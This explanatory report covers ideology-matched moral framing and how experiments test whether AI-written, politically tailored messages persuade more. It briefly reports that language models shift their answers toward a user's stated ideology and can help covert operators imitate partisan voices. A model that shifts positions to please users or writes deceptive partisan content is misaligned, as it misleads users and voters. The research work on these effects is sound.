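# Ideology-matched framing in AI-written messages: whether it persuades more, and how that is tested

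## What ideology-matched framing is and why it might persuade

Ideology-matched framing means arguing for a political position from values that the reader's own side tends to hold. One example is the case for a carbon tax, a charge on fuels based on the carbon dioxide they release when burned. An advocate can appeal to fairness by arguing that climate change falls hardest on poor households that did little to cause it, and that the government can return the revenue to everyone in equal shares. The same advocate can appeal to loyalty to country by arguing that the tax reduces the nation's dependence on fuel from hostile governments and protects the land that earlier generations handed down. Both versions have the same stance, that the reader should support the tax, but they differ in their frame, meaning the reasons and values given for that stance.

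A matched message argues for a position using values or concerns associated with the reader's political ideology. A mismatched message argues for the same position using values associated with the other political side. The same text can therefore be matched for one reader and mismatched for another. Americans tend to associate concern for equality with liberals and patriotism with conservatives, so the fairness version is matched for a liberal and mismatched for a conservative. A generic message also supports the position, but it is written without information about the reader. It can still appeal to particular values. For example, a generic case for a carbon tax may rely on fairness, which would suit some readers better than others. What an experiment can show depends on which of these versions the researcher compares and whether some participants read no message.

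Much of the interest in ideology-matched framing comes from a narrower technique, moral reframing. Feinberg and Willer (2019) define it in *Moral reframing* as framing a position that someone would not normally support so that it fits that person's moral values. In their example, an advocate could present same-sex marriage to conservatives as a matter of patriotism (gay Americans are proud and patriotic Americans) instead of equal rights. Ideology-matched framing also covers easier cases, such as a fairness appeal to a liberal who already likes the carbon tax.

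### Changing the frame and nothing else

In ideology-matched framing, the writer keeps the stance fixed and changes the language and beliefs used to defend it. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a stance to defend, such as that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics. They told it to use the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or a partisan Republican, even where the stance clashed with that party's usual views. GPT-4 therefore had to write a Republican case for mandates and a Democratic case against them. For the generic version, the researchers left out the partisan role and asked only for a persuasive argument of the same length, about 187 words.

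Unless its stance is fixed, a model that knows the reader's politics may change the position it argues for as well as the reasons. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, put questions on ten contested topics to ten models and found that the answers moved towards whatever ideology the user had stated. Wording alone could also move the answers. When the researchers swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", without changing the underlying question, the models with downloadable weights switched sides in 16.9% of matched pairs and the closed models in 4.2%. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), the change of position is deliberate. The prompt casts the model as a party strategist, gives it a voter's answers to moral questions, and asks which position on a policy the party should adopt to attract that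 voter. To attract a voter who dislikes taxes, the model could drop the carbon tax, which would not be framing because the position itself changes.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses the reverse arrangement, keeping the position fixed and varying the speaker's politics. A left-wing speaker may defend a conservative position and a right-wing speaker a progressive one, each with characteristic arguments. The audience consisted of language models, so the results provide little evidence about people.

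A party cue is also different from the frame. It is an explicit sign of which party or political camp a message comes from, such as a logo or the words "as a lifelong Republican". Cues can persuade by themselves, so Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4 to leave them out and not to refer openly to liberals or conservatives.

Messages can also be personalised by traits other than ideology. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked a GPT-3 model for one iPhone advertisement aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another aimed at someone "reserved and quiet". A campaign could also write one carbon-tax leaflet for pensioners and another for students. Microtargeting, the choosing or writing of messages for people according to data about them, often mixes such traits with ideology. If a message matched to the reader's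 age, personality and politics works, that success doesn't show whether matching the politics mattered.

### Which values go with which side

To match a message to a reader's ideology, a writer needs some account of what liberals and conservatives care about. Research on moral reframing mostly uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds. Care is concern about suffering, and fairness is concern about rights, justice and equal treatment. Loyalty means putting one's group or country first, authority means respect for tradition and rank, and purity means protecting what is sacred or clean from degradation. Psychologists call care and fairness the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three the "binding" foundations because they hold groups together.

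Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, proposed as a first approximation that liberals value virtues based on two of five moral foundations, care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, found this pattern in people's ratings of how relevant various concerns were to them, their judgments of moral statements, their responses to taboo trade-offs, and the words of religious sermons.

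The pattern is lopsided because conservatives in these studies also valued care and fairness, but spread their concern more evenly than liberals did. A fairness argument for a carbon tax should therefore be less foreign to a conservative than a purity argument is to a liberal, so mismatched framing may not weaken a message equally for both groups.

In *Moral foundations and political orientation*, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) pooled 89 samples with 33,804 participants, along with data from 192,870 visitors to a popular website for moral questionnaires. They confirmed the basic moral difference between liberals and conservatives. But the website's figures looked inflated, perhaps because people with a keen interest in politics chose to take part. The link between morality and politics also varied between countries and between Black and White respondents.

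*Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, also revised the foundations, using data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality and proportionality. Proportionality is the idea that rewards and penalties should follow what each person contributed or did. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives and conservatives both value proportionality, but progressives give special weight to equality. In a message about the carbon tax, "the poor suffer most" appeals to equality and would count as a liberal frame. "Whoever pollutes should pay" is also an argument from fairness, but it appeals to proportionality, so it may suit conservatives just as well as liberals.

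People also apply their values selectively. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, Voelkel and Brandt (2018) rewrote a standard questionnaire so that its items concerned liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. An item about justice in general, for example, became one about justice for one of those groups. Liberals endorsed fairness more than conservatives did when it was fairness for liberals or the middle class, but there was no reliable gap when it was fairness for conservatives. Conservatives endorsed the binding foundations more strongly even when the items named the middle class. The moral divide is therefore partly genuine and partly a matter of which side benefits. This means an advocate needs to match both the foundation and the group to the audience, since an appeal to trade union loyalty, for example, is unlikely to persuade conservatives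 to support a carbon tax.

### How a match could persuade

Feinberg and Willer's leading explanation is that the message fits the reader's values. People tend to experience their moral convictions as truths about the world rather than as preferences, so an argument built on one is hard to dismiss. A conservative who believes that citizens owe something to their country already accepts the first premise of a loyalty argument for a carbon tax. To reject the argument, she has to dispute that the tax serves the country. Familiar values may also make a text easier to take in. In one environmental study they review, conservatives' greater willingness to act was associated with finding the message clear and relatable.

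The evidence for fit comes largely from mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether an intermediate perception accounts for an effect. Readers of reframed arguments reported more overlap between the argument and their own convictions, and that reported overlap accounted for the change in attitude. This is limited support, because someone who liked a message for other reasons might also say afterwards that it agreed with her values.

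A second route is the reader's impression of the writer. People are more easily persuaded by those who resemble them, which psychologists call the similarity principle, and a text full of patriotic language suggests a conservative author even if it names no party. In another environmental study that Feinberg and Willer review, reframed appeals persuaded conservative readers largely because they thought the values came from a conservative source. If this is the main route, frames and party cues are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because the frame would work by hinting at the writer's party. But it can hardly be the only route, because conservatives in a different experiment gave more support to a Democratic presidential candidate when he appealed to patriotism and tradition than when he appealed to social justice, even though they knew his party.

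Matching a message to the reader's ideology may also make the reader less defensive. Feinberg and Willer argue that moral language from the other side can offend people, harden their existing views and increase their hostility to opponents. A matched message would avoid provoking this reaction, so the reader would weigh the argument instead of looking for reasons to reject it. The matched message could then persuade more than a mismatched one without being especially good, because the mismatched one repels readers.

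### Reasons to expect little

Coppock (2022) challenges the idea of defensive reading in *Persuasion in Parallel*, drawing on a series of randomised trials to argue that backlash against unwelcome information is rare to nonexistent. His main claim is that everyone who receives persuasive information moves in the same direction by about the same amount. In his example, reported in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue, just talk data*, people receive evidence that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate. Supporters and opponents of the policy both come to like it somewhat more, and the gap between them remains.

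If the same holds for frames, the fairness case for a carbon tax would move liberals and conservatives equally, and so would the loyalty case. One might be stronger, but it would be stronger for everybody, so sorting readers by ideology would gain nothing. Coppock's claim does not quite establish this, because it concerns persuasive information, and an appeal to patriotism may contain no new information. "About the same amount" also leaves room for small differences, which could matter to a campaign that reaches millions. Even so, anyone who expects a large benefit from matching has to explain why frames should behave so differently from facts.

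Prior agreement also limits the benefit. Feinberg and Willer report that in most moral reframing studies, the frame made no detectable difference to people who already backed the policy, possibly because their support had little room to rise. A liberal who supports the carbon tax may keep supporting it whichever version they read, and an average over all readers would then understate any effect of the match on opponents.

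Finally, the writer may misjudge the reader's values. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) reported that people exaggerate the moral differences between liberals and conservatives. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked several language models where Democrats and Republicans stand on policy issues. The models' answers exaggerated the parties' positions more than human guesses did. A writer with that tendency could give a mildly patriotic reader a message full of strong patriotic appeals.

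### What changes when a language model does the writing

People seldom reframe their arguments unprompted. Feinberg and Willer report that when researchers offered a cash prize for persuading political opponents, fewer than 10% of participants argued from the opponents' values. Yet when participants saw a reframed argument beside an ordinary one, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives correctly picked the reframed one as more persuasive to the other side. It seems that most could recognise the technique but did not think of it or did not know how to use it. Some people also object to it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, trace opposition among American liberals to concerns about integrity, since the technique can require advocates to invoke values they do not share.

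Language models remove most of the practical difficulty of writing matched messages. Simmons (2022) showed in *Moral Mimicry* that models of the GPT-3 generation, when told to take a liberal or conservative identity, produced text with the corresponding moral biases. Matz and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask ChatGPT for a short political advertisement in favour of climate action, tailored to people who score high on fairness, and then asked for one tailored to loyalty. The fairness version focused on low-income communities and people of colour, who suffer most from climate change, and the loyalty version focused on protecting one's community and country.

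Matz and colleagues describe personalised persuasion as two steps, working out what the reader is like and then writing a message to suit. Software had already automated much of the first step by estimating traits from Facebook likes, posts or card spending, but a person still had to write every version of the message. In their experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited eight political consultants to write 18 messages, while for GPT-4 they inserted the words "Democrat" or "Republican" into a template. Once a template exists, adapting it to another issue or audience takes almost no extra work, and a campaign can write dozens of variants and test which of them work. In a conversation, the model may not need a separate profile, because users reveal their politics as they talk.

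Language models also make ideology-matched framing easier for people who want to deceive, since a covert operator can use one to write like a member of either political camp without knowing anyone in it. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used thousands of automated accounts that posed as liberal Americans to discourage liberals from voting for Hillary Clinton. Researchers still dispute how much such operations achieve, but the operations rely on convincingly imitating a group's values, and Hackenburg and colleagues designed their study partly to measure how much that imitation adds to persuasion.

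Public-health agencies and mediators can use the technique honestly. Kodapanakkal et al., in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, note that scholars have recommended moral framing for messages about COVID-19. For example, an official might present vaccination to one audience as care for the vulnerable and to another as a duty to the country. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) assessed how well people could reframe an argument for someone who disagrees with them after using an educational app about moral differences. Simmons's slides on moral mimicry list more effective disinformation among the risks and dialogue between groups among the possible benefits.

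Feinberg and Willer hope that reframing could also reduce hostility, whether or not it persuades, because a person has to find out what opponents value to reframe an argument well. This benefit depends on a person making that effort. An advocate who has a model write the conservative case for a carbon tax can send it to thousands of conservatives without learning what they value.

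## How an experiment isolates the effect of the frame

To test whether matched messages persuade more, researchers randomly assign readers to groups that each read a different text, then ask everyone the same questions about the issue. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they read anything. If the groups' average answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from what they read. Whether that difference has anything to do with ideology depends on which groups the researcher compares.

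### Three comparisons

Suppose that readers rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100. In this invented example, a control group that reads nothing about the tax averages 50. The average is 56 after a generic message, 55 after a matched one and 51 after a mismatched one. A researcher can subtract these averages in three ways:

- Persuasive effect = matched average − control average = 55 − 50 = +5
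- Match effect = matched average − mismatched average = 55 − 51 = +4
- Gain over generic = matched average − generic average = 55 − 56 = −1

An advocate needs the persuasive effect to learn whether sending the matched message beats staying silent. That effect is not evidence that ideology matters, because the generic message also has a persuasive effect, and a larger one (+6). A psychologist needs the match effect to learn whether it matters whose values a message appeals to. A campaign needs the gain over generic to decide whether to write separate versions for liberals and conservatives, and here it would do better to send everyone the generic message.

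The match effect can be large simply because the mismatched message is poor. In the example, the mismatched message scores 5 points below the generic one, so even with a 4-point match effect, the matched message scores 1 point below the generic one. A study with only matched and mismatched versions would show a benefit that no campaign could use, because no campaign would send conservatives the liberal version. Without a control group, the researcher also couldn't tell whether the matched message persuaded anyone. Averages of 50 for the matched message and 46 for the mismatched one would give the same match effect of 4, but the matched readers would be no more supportive than people who had read nothing.

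A mismatched group is useful even to a researcher who only wants to know how much more matched messages persuade than generic ones. Asking a language model to tailor a message may change the text in ways unrelated to fit, for example by making it chattier or more stereotyped. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, therefore had GPT-4 tailor some messages to the wrong personal details, so that they had the side effects of tailoring without the fit. The experiment also included correctly tailored messages, generic messages and a control group.

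The gain also depends on how good the generic message is. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as a political persuasion expert in both the tailored and the generic conditions. In the partisan role-play experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the instructions for role-play told GPT-4 to select arguments that a partisan would find persuasive, while the generic instructions gave no advice on strategy. If the role-play messages had been more persuasive, the extra advice might have been the reason.

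Some researchers send control participants straight to the questions. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) instead had theirs either read about board games or discuss them with a chatbot, so that they too spent time reading or chatting before they answered. The two control groups gave similar answers, which suggests that a conversation with a chatbot does not by itself shift political attitudes.

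### Showing both frames to both sides

A message that works well on conservatives may be well matched to them, or it may be a good message that would work on anybody. To separate these possibilities, researchers use a crossed design, in which some liberals and some conservatives read the liberal frame, and others from each side read the conservative frame. Here are invented averages for support for the carbon tax:

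| Readers | After the liberal frame | After the conservative frame | Matched minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 58 | 56 | +2 |
| Conservatives | 50 | 56 | +6 |

Matched messages average 57 (the mean of 58 and 56) and mismatched messages average 53 (the mean of 56 and 50), so the match effect is 4 points. Across both groups, the conservative frame averages 56 and the liberal frame 54, a difference of 2 points. This difference adds to the match effect among conservatives and subtracts from it among liberals, so testing only conservatives would give an effect of 6 points, and testing only liberals would give 2.

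The same four averages would also result if the two frames were equally strong and conservatives responded more to a matching frame. An experiment with only one pair of frames can't distinguish this explanation from a stronger conservative frame. Averaging over the two sides gives a match effect of 4 in either case.

The crossed design compares liberals only with other liberals who read a different frame, and does the same for conservatives. If everyone read the liberal frame, support for the tax would be 8 points higher among liberals than among conservatives, but liberals may have supported it more before they read anything. The researcher also has to ask about ideology before showing the message, because a stirring text might change how people describe themselves.

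The mix of readers also affects the raw difference between matched and mismatched readers. If 70% of the participants in the example were liberals, that difference would be 3.2 points instead of 4. Researchers can avoid this by giving each side equal weight or by recruiting equal numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to equal numbers, with 2,454 Democrats and 2,501 Republicans. Some studies instead report the interaction, which is the conservative frame's advantage among conservatives (+6) minus its advantage among liberals (−2). The interaction here is 8, twice the match effect, so anyone comparing studies needs to check which figure each one reports.

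Some frames also appeal to people they were not written for. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) asked Chinese adults to compare messages that GPT-4 had written for people with different personalities. Whatever their own personalities, participants on the whole preferred the disaster relief appeal written for agreeable people and the music festival advertisement written for extraverts. If the researchers had tested the festival advertisement only on extraverts, they might have concluded that extraverts preferred it because it matched their personality, when introverts preferred it too.

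### Keeping the rest of the message the same

Random assignment makes the readers alike, but the texts can still differ in more than their frame. In the carbon-tax example that opened the previous section, the fairness version mentioned that the government can return the revenue in equal shares, while the loyalty version left this out. A conservative who preferred the fairness version might have preferred it because of the refund. To compare the frames, a researcher has to put the refund in both versions or in neither.

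The experiment needs to hold constant the facts, policy details, stance, length, tone and any party cues. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term confounding features for everything in a text, other than the feature under study, that influences the outcome. Length is one example. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) had British respondents judge pairs of political arguments. Of the seven background features they measured, including emotional language and readability, only length had a clear effect, with longer arguments seeming more persuasive. If conservative versions of a message tend to be longer, they may be more persuasive for that reason alone.

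Readers also draw conclusions that the text never states. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that calling a country "a democracy" changes where people think it is. Similarly, a patriotic case for a carbon tax might lead readers to assume that the tax exempts American factories. Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, in which researchers ask about beliefs that the treatment should not affect and compare the answers across groups. If readers of the loyalty version expect a lower tax rate than readers of the fairness version, then the groups differ in more than the values they read about. Asking people to think about a scenario in the abstract did not solve the problem. Stating background details helped, but only with those details and others closely tied to them, so every version should state the tax rate, the refund and any exemptions.

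As the previous section explained, patriotic language may persuade conservatives partly because they take the writer for a conservative. Whether to count this inference as part of the frame's effect depends on the purpose of the experiment. A campaign has no reason to remove it, since its real readers would make the same guess. But a psychologist testing whether shared values persuade has to measure it, for example by asking readers which party they think the author supports.

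*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes two effects that a researcher could estimate for an attribute of a text. The isolated effect excludes any influence from the rest of the wording, while the natural effect includes the language that tends to come with the attribute. A loyalty frame, for example, tends to come with soldiers, flags and a solemn tone. A campaign would want to know the natural effect of such a message, while a researcher testing a theory about loyalty as a value needs to know the isolated effect.

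Frames are difficult to isolate completely because an appeal to a value usually rests on a factual claim. The fairness case for a carbon tax relies on a claim about who suffers most from climate change, and the loyalty case relies on a claim about foreign fuel. A researcher could include both claims in both versions and vary only the value emphasised. This would make the comparison cleaner, but the messages would be blander than real campaign messages.

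### How language models help and get in the way

A language model makes some of this control easier because the researcher can give it the same instructions for both frames, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their template. Human writers may be better at arguing for their own side. The political consultants in the Hackenburg experiment were all Democrats, and the researchers acknowledge that the consultants may have written worse messages for positions they opposed. Argyle and colleagues compare a language model to a well-trained confederate (an assistant who plays a scripted part in an experiment) because the model can vary its arguments while keeping a consistent tone, style and format.

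But identical instructions can still produce different content. In their first study, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for smartwatch advertisements aimed at people who were either artistic and open to new experiences or down-to-earth and traditional. The traditional version described health data, calls and payments. The artistic version called the watch "a timepiece of art" and included little about what it could do. The researchers tested two products and two personality traits, and found a reliable matching effect in only one of the four combinations. In a second study, they told GPT-4 to include the same core features in every version, and found matching effects in nearly all the comparisons.

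This is good evidence that content can drift, but weaker evidence that fixing the content reveals the true effect. The two studies used different participants and only one text per version, so the second set of texts may have been better for other reasons. Participants also rated the messages side by side, which is different from measuring a change in attitude. Still, fixing the content takes little effort. In the carbon-tax case, the researcher could list three facts about the tax and require the model to include them in every version.

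Researchers can also write one message and have a model rewrite it in the other frame. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) uses this kind of rewriting to create versions of a text that are missing from existing data, and warns that biases in the model can affect whether the rewrite changes only the intended attribute. A model told to make a text more conservative might also make it angrier, so researchers have to check the rewrites.

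Argyle and colleagues did this by converting each text into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and plotting the results. The full texts clustered separately by persuasion strategy. When the researchers plotted one-sentence summaries of the main arguments, the clusters largely overlapped, apart from the expected split between liberal and conservative positions. They took this as a good sign because they wanted the strategies to differ in delivery, not in argument. In an experiment on ideology-matched framing, the same overlap would suggest a problem, because matched and mismatched messages should share a stance and basic facts but give different reasons.

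Researchers can also adjust for unwanted differences afterwards. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that simple estimates from AI-written texts can be badly biased because each text combines the feature under study with other features. Roughly, they remove the influence of those other features statistically before estimating the effect. This is useful where the features vary separately, but if every loyalty message is angry and every fairness message is calm, there are no calm loyalty messages to compare with the calm fairness messages.

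### Why one message per frame is not enough

Using only one text per frame is a problem even when the facts, length and tone are controlled. If the fairness message happens to contain a memorable line, any difference in persuasion may come from that line rather than from the frame. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, stress that using too few examples casts doubt on whether the researcher has tested the intended concept at all, as well as limiting how far the result generalises.

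Blumenau and Lauderdale tested 336 arguments, one for each of 14 types of rhetoric on each side of 12 British policy issues. The types differed modestly in average persuasiveness, but arguments of the same type differed far more. An appeal to national greatness was fairly persuasive against fracking and much less so against expanding Heathrow airport. A researcher who tested only one of those issues could have concluded that patriotic appeals work fairly well or that they work much less well, depending on the issue. Because the study had only one argument of each type for each side of an issue, its results mix differences between issues with differences in the quality of the writing. Both kinds of difference are a problem for a researcher who relies on a single text.

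The crossed design removes part of this variation from the match effect. Each text is matched for one side and mismatched for the other, so a text that is more persuasive to everyone raises both averages equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The design does not remove the effect of details that appeal more to one side for reasons unrelated to the frame, such as a mention of a church charity that pleases conservatives.

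The gain over generic has no such protection, because the generic messages are separate texts. If comparable messages vary in strength with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 points, an experiment with one liberal, one conservative and one generic text would typically misestimate the gain by about 3.7 points because of chance differences in the writing alone. Recruiting more readers would not reduce this error. Using three texts of each kind would reduce it to about 2.1 points, and using twelve to about 1.1.

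Another solution is to have a language model write a new text for every reader. Argyle and colleagues did this for their persuasive messages, as did Hackenburg and Margetts, so the result could not depend on one well-written sentence. But thousands of messages written from one prompt may share the same patterns. Hackenburg and colleagues, who used three messages for each combination of condition, issue and stance, caution that even small changes to a prompt might alter the messages. A thorough test would therefore vary the prompt as well as the text.

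Researchers disagree about how many messages an experiment needs. Blumenau and Lauderdale favour many messages, each seen by relatively few people, because they want to know how a type of argument performs across many cases. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten well-chosen examples are often more than enough if the researcher looks at the result for each one. He reanalysed a study which reported that people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if it was intentional. Only 11 of the study's 20 scenarios showed a statistically significant effect individually. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself either deliberately or while chopping vegetables, and participants may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him. Averaging over hundreds of scenarios could still hide such a flaw.

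A few carefully paired messages can show whether ideology makes the difference, while a large and varied set gives a better idea of what a campaign could expect in general. Experiments also need to sample a range of issues. Clifford and Rainey (2023), in *The Limits of Single-Topic Experiments*, calculate that in a representative case, a one-topic study's confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) might be only half as wide as it should be for the typical effect across topics. A study of the carbon tax alone could therefore look twice as precise about framing in general as it really is.

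### Checking that the message matched and that people read it

A manipulation check tests whether participants received the intended treatment. Before the experiment, independent judges can read the messages and say which audience each one suits. Xu and colleagues gave this task to ten psychology graduate students, who identified the intended personality every time, even for the smartwatch advertisements whose content had drifted. Judges can therefore confirm that a frame is recognisable and still miss that one message makes a weaker case.

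Researchers can also ask the participants themselves. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked readers which party a message's author supported, the readers identified the party GPT-4 was playing only 46% of the time. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have represented partisans' beliefs poorly, but they had also told it to hide its party. And a conservative could find an appeal to tradition convincing without wondering how the author votes, so asking readers whether the message reflects their own values would be a more direct check of ideology-matched framing.

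Hackenburg and Margetts came closer to this by asking whether the message would persuade someone similar to the reader. Readers of correctly tailored messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to answer "somewhat similar". Teeny and Matz argued in a published response that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough for a fair test. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that this could explain the lack of a benefit, but defended the personal details they had used as the kind campaigns actually have. When a check shows such a small difference, a null result could mean that matching does not work or that the messages hardly matched.

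Manipulation checks should come after the questions about the issue, because asking people whether a message suits conservatives reveals what the study is about. Attention checks, which are simple questions or instructions that careless participants get wrong, are best placed before the message, because the message can affect who passes a later check. For example, if conservatives skim the fairness version because it irritates them, removing everyone who cannot recall the text would leave conservatives who are unusually tolerant of fairness arguments, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

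People who abandon the survey create the same problem. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 66 of the participants who passed the initial checks (1.4%) left before answering the main questions, and the researchers found no evidence that the dropout rate differed between conditions. A loss that small could hardly distort the results much. The comparison would be hard to trust if, for example, 15% of readers dropped out after mismatched messages and 5% after matched ones.

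### How many readers it takes

Individual attitudes vary far more than messages move them, so an experiment needs many participants to detect a small effect. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

n per group = 15.7 × variance ÷ difference²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the difference is the smallest effect the researcher wants to detect. The constant 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². It corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the test's power), using a two-sided test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none.

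Suppose support for the carbon tax has a standard deviation of 25 points, so its variance is 625. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 15.7 × 625 ÷ 25, or about 390 people per group. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 15.7 × 625 ÷ 4, or about 2,450 people per group. An experiment with control, generic, matched and mismatched groups of that size would need about 9,800 people. Testing whether one kind of reader responds more than another would take even more.

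When a study is too small, reading "no significant difference" as "no difference" can easily mislead. With 390 people per group, an estimated gain of 1 point would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2.5 to +4.5. That range is consistent with matching doing slight harm or helping enough to make the matched message well worth sending.

Asking about the issue both before and after the message can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Much of the variation in final answers comes from opinions people already held, and the first measurement lets the researcher account for it. If the correlation between the two answers is r, the required sample shrinks to about 1 − r² of its original size. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36%, so detecting the 5-point difference takes about 140 people per group and the 2-point difference about 880. Argyle and colleagues used this design and also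 averaged three questions about the issue to reduce noise. They report enough power to detect differences of 2 percentage points with only about 300 people in each group.

Many researchers have avoided asking the outcome question twice because they fear people will guess the study's purpose or repeat their first answer to stay consistent. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this concern by running six well-known experiments on three samples totaling 13,163 American adults. Some participants answered the outcome question once and others twice. Asking twice produced a smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In the experiment closest to this report's subject, which framed genetically modified foods positively or negatively, the effect was 10% to 20% smaller.

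Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, and a sample-size calculation supports this. If asking twice shrank a true match effect of 2 points by 20%, to 1.6, detecting it would take about 1,380 people per group, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the first and second answers. That is far fewer than the 2,450 needed to detect the full 2 points by asking only once. But the estimated effect would be too small, which matters when comparing it with an estimate from a study that asked only once.

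### Guarding against lucky results

A framing experiment with three issues and two stances allows six tests for a match effect. If no real effect exists and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold is about 26%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore required a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect) below 0.008 for their results on individual issues. Xu and colleagues used a less strict method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results a researcher calls significant.

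These corrections work only if readers know how many tests the researcher ran. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, which makes it harder to test ten outcomes and report only the best one. Researchers can still depart from the plan if they disclose it. Hackenburg and Margetts, for example, added participants' party, ideology and political knowledge to their analysis to make the estimates more precise, and reported that this did not change the overall results.

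A preregistered plan should also name the comparison that will decide the question. Suppose that matched messages raise support by 5 points over the control group and mismatched ones by 3, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2 points. The match effect is the difference between the two, only 2 points, which is well within what chance could produce. The 5-point gain is statistically significant and the 3-point gain is not, but that does not show that matching made the message work.

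## Experiments with messages written by people

Before researchers used language models to write matched messages, psychologists wrote their own and tested them on American readers. Experiments on persuasion had found that messages tend to work better when they suit some trait of the reader, such as the reader's goals. The psychologists combined this finding with moral foundations theory, which lists values on which liberals and conservatives differ. Together these suggested that political arguments often fail because advocates appeal to their own values instead of their opponents'.

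Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, found signs that campaigners describe environmental policies in liberal terms. Coders scored 51 online videos from 0 to 6 on how far each drew on the five moral foundations. Care averaged 3.66, and no other foundation averaged above 2.69. Care also came first in 232 newspaper opinion articles, though by a smaller margin. If conservatives resist environmental policies partly because of this liberal framing, describing the policies in conservative terms should win some of them over.

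### Arguing for a policy in the opponents' terms

Feinberg and Willer randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three texts. One described the harm people do to nature and urged readers to protect it. Another appealed to purity, describing how contaminated the environment has become and urging readers to clean it up. The third, read by the control group, was a history of neckties.

In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), the same two researchers extended the method to other policies and to liberal readers. They told liberals that the military helps disadvantaged Americans escape poverty, and that making English the official language would protect immigrants from discrimination. They told conservatives that universal health care would mean fewer infected and diseased Americans, and that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic. The table shows the results for each matched message's intended readers,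 in points on the attitude scale. The 2015 scales ran from 1 to 5.

| Policy | Participants | Target readers | Matched minus mismatched | Matched minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection (2013) | 308 | Conservatives | +0.60 | +0.39 |
| Obamacare | 258 | Conservatives | +0.38 | No control group |
| Military spending | 306 | Liberals | +0.52 | No control group |
| Same-sex marriage | 261 | Conservatives | +0.58 | +0.52 |
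| Official English | 278 | Liberals | No mismatched group | +0.42 |

The first column of results shows the match effect among the target readers, and the second shows the persuasive effect. In the marriage experiment, conservatives who read the mismatched fairness article scored about the same as the control group, so nearly all of the match effect came from the matched article persuading its readers. In the environmental experiment, about a third of the match effect came from conservatives scoring lower than the control group after reading the mismatched care message, although Feinberg and Willer did not treat that difference as a real effect.

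Most of the differences are around half a point, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Obamacare runs from 0.03 to 0.72, and the same articles made no statistically significant difference to conservatives' support for universal health care in general. The effects also shrink when averaged over liberals and conservatives. Conservatives supported military spending equally after either article, so the average match effect was about 0.27, half the figure for liberals alone. For same-sex marriage it was about 0.51, because liberals also supported it more after the article written in their own terms.

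The "conservatives" in these experiments were only slightly right of centre. Feinberg and Willer estimated effects for readers one standard deviation to the right or left of the sample's average, and the samples leaned left. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, their typical conservative therefore scored between 4.4 and 4.9, and their typical liberal scored close to 2. The experiments provide good evidence about firm liberals and people just right of centre, but much less about committed conservatives.

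The frames also differed in content. The purity message about the environment came with pictures of a smog-covered city and a person drinking dirty water, and the care message with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and cracked earth. Conservatives felt more disgust after the purity message, and this partly accounted for the change in their attitudes, as the theory predicts. But dirty drinking water is also a more personal threat than a barren reef, and with one text per frame, the experiment can't separate the effect of the purity framing from the effect of the personal threat.

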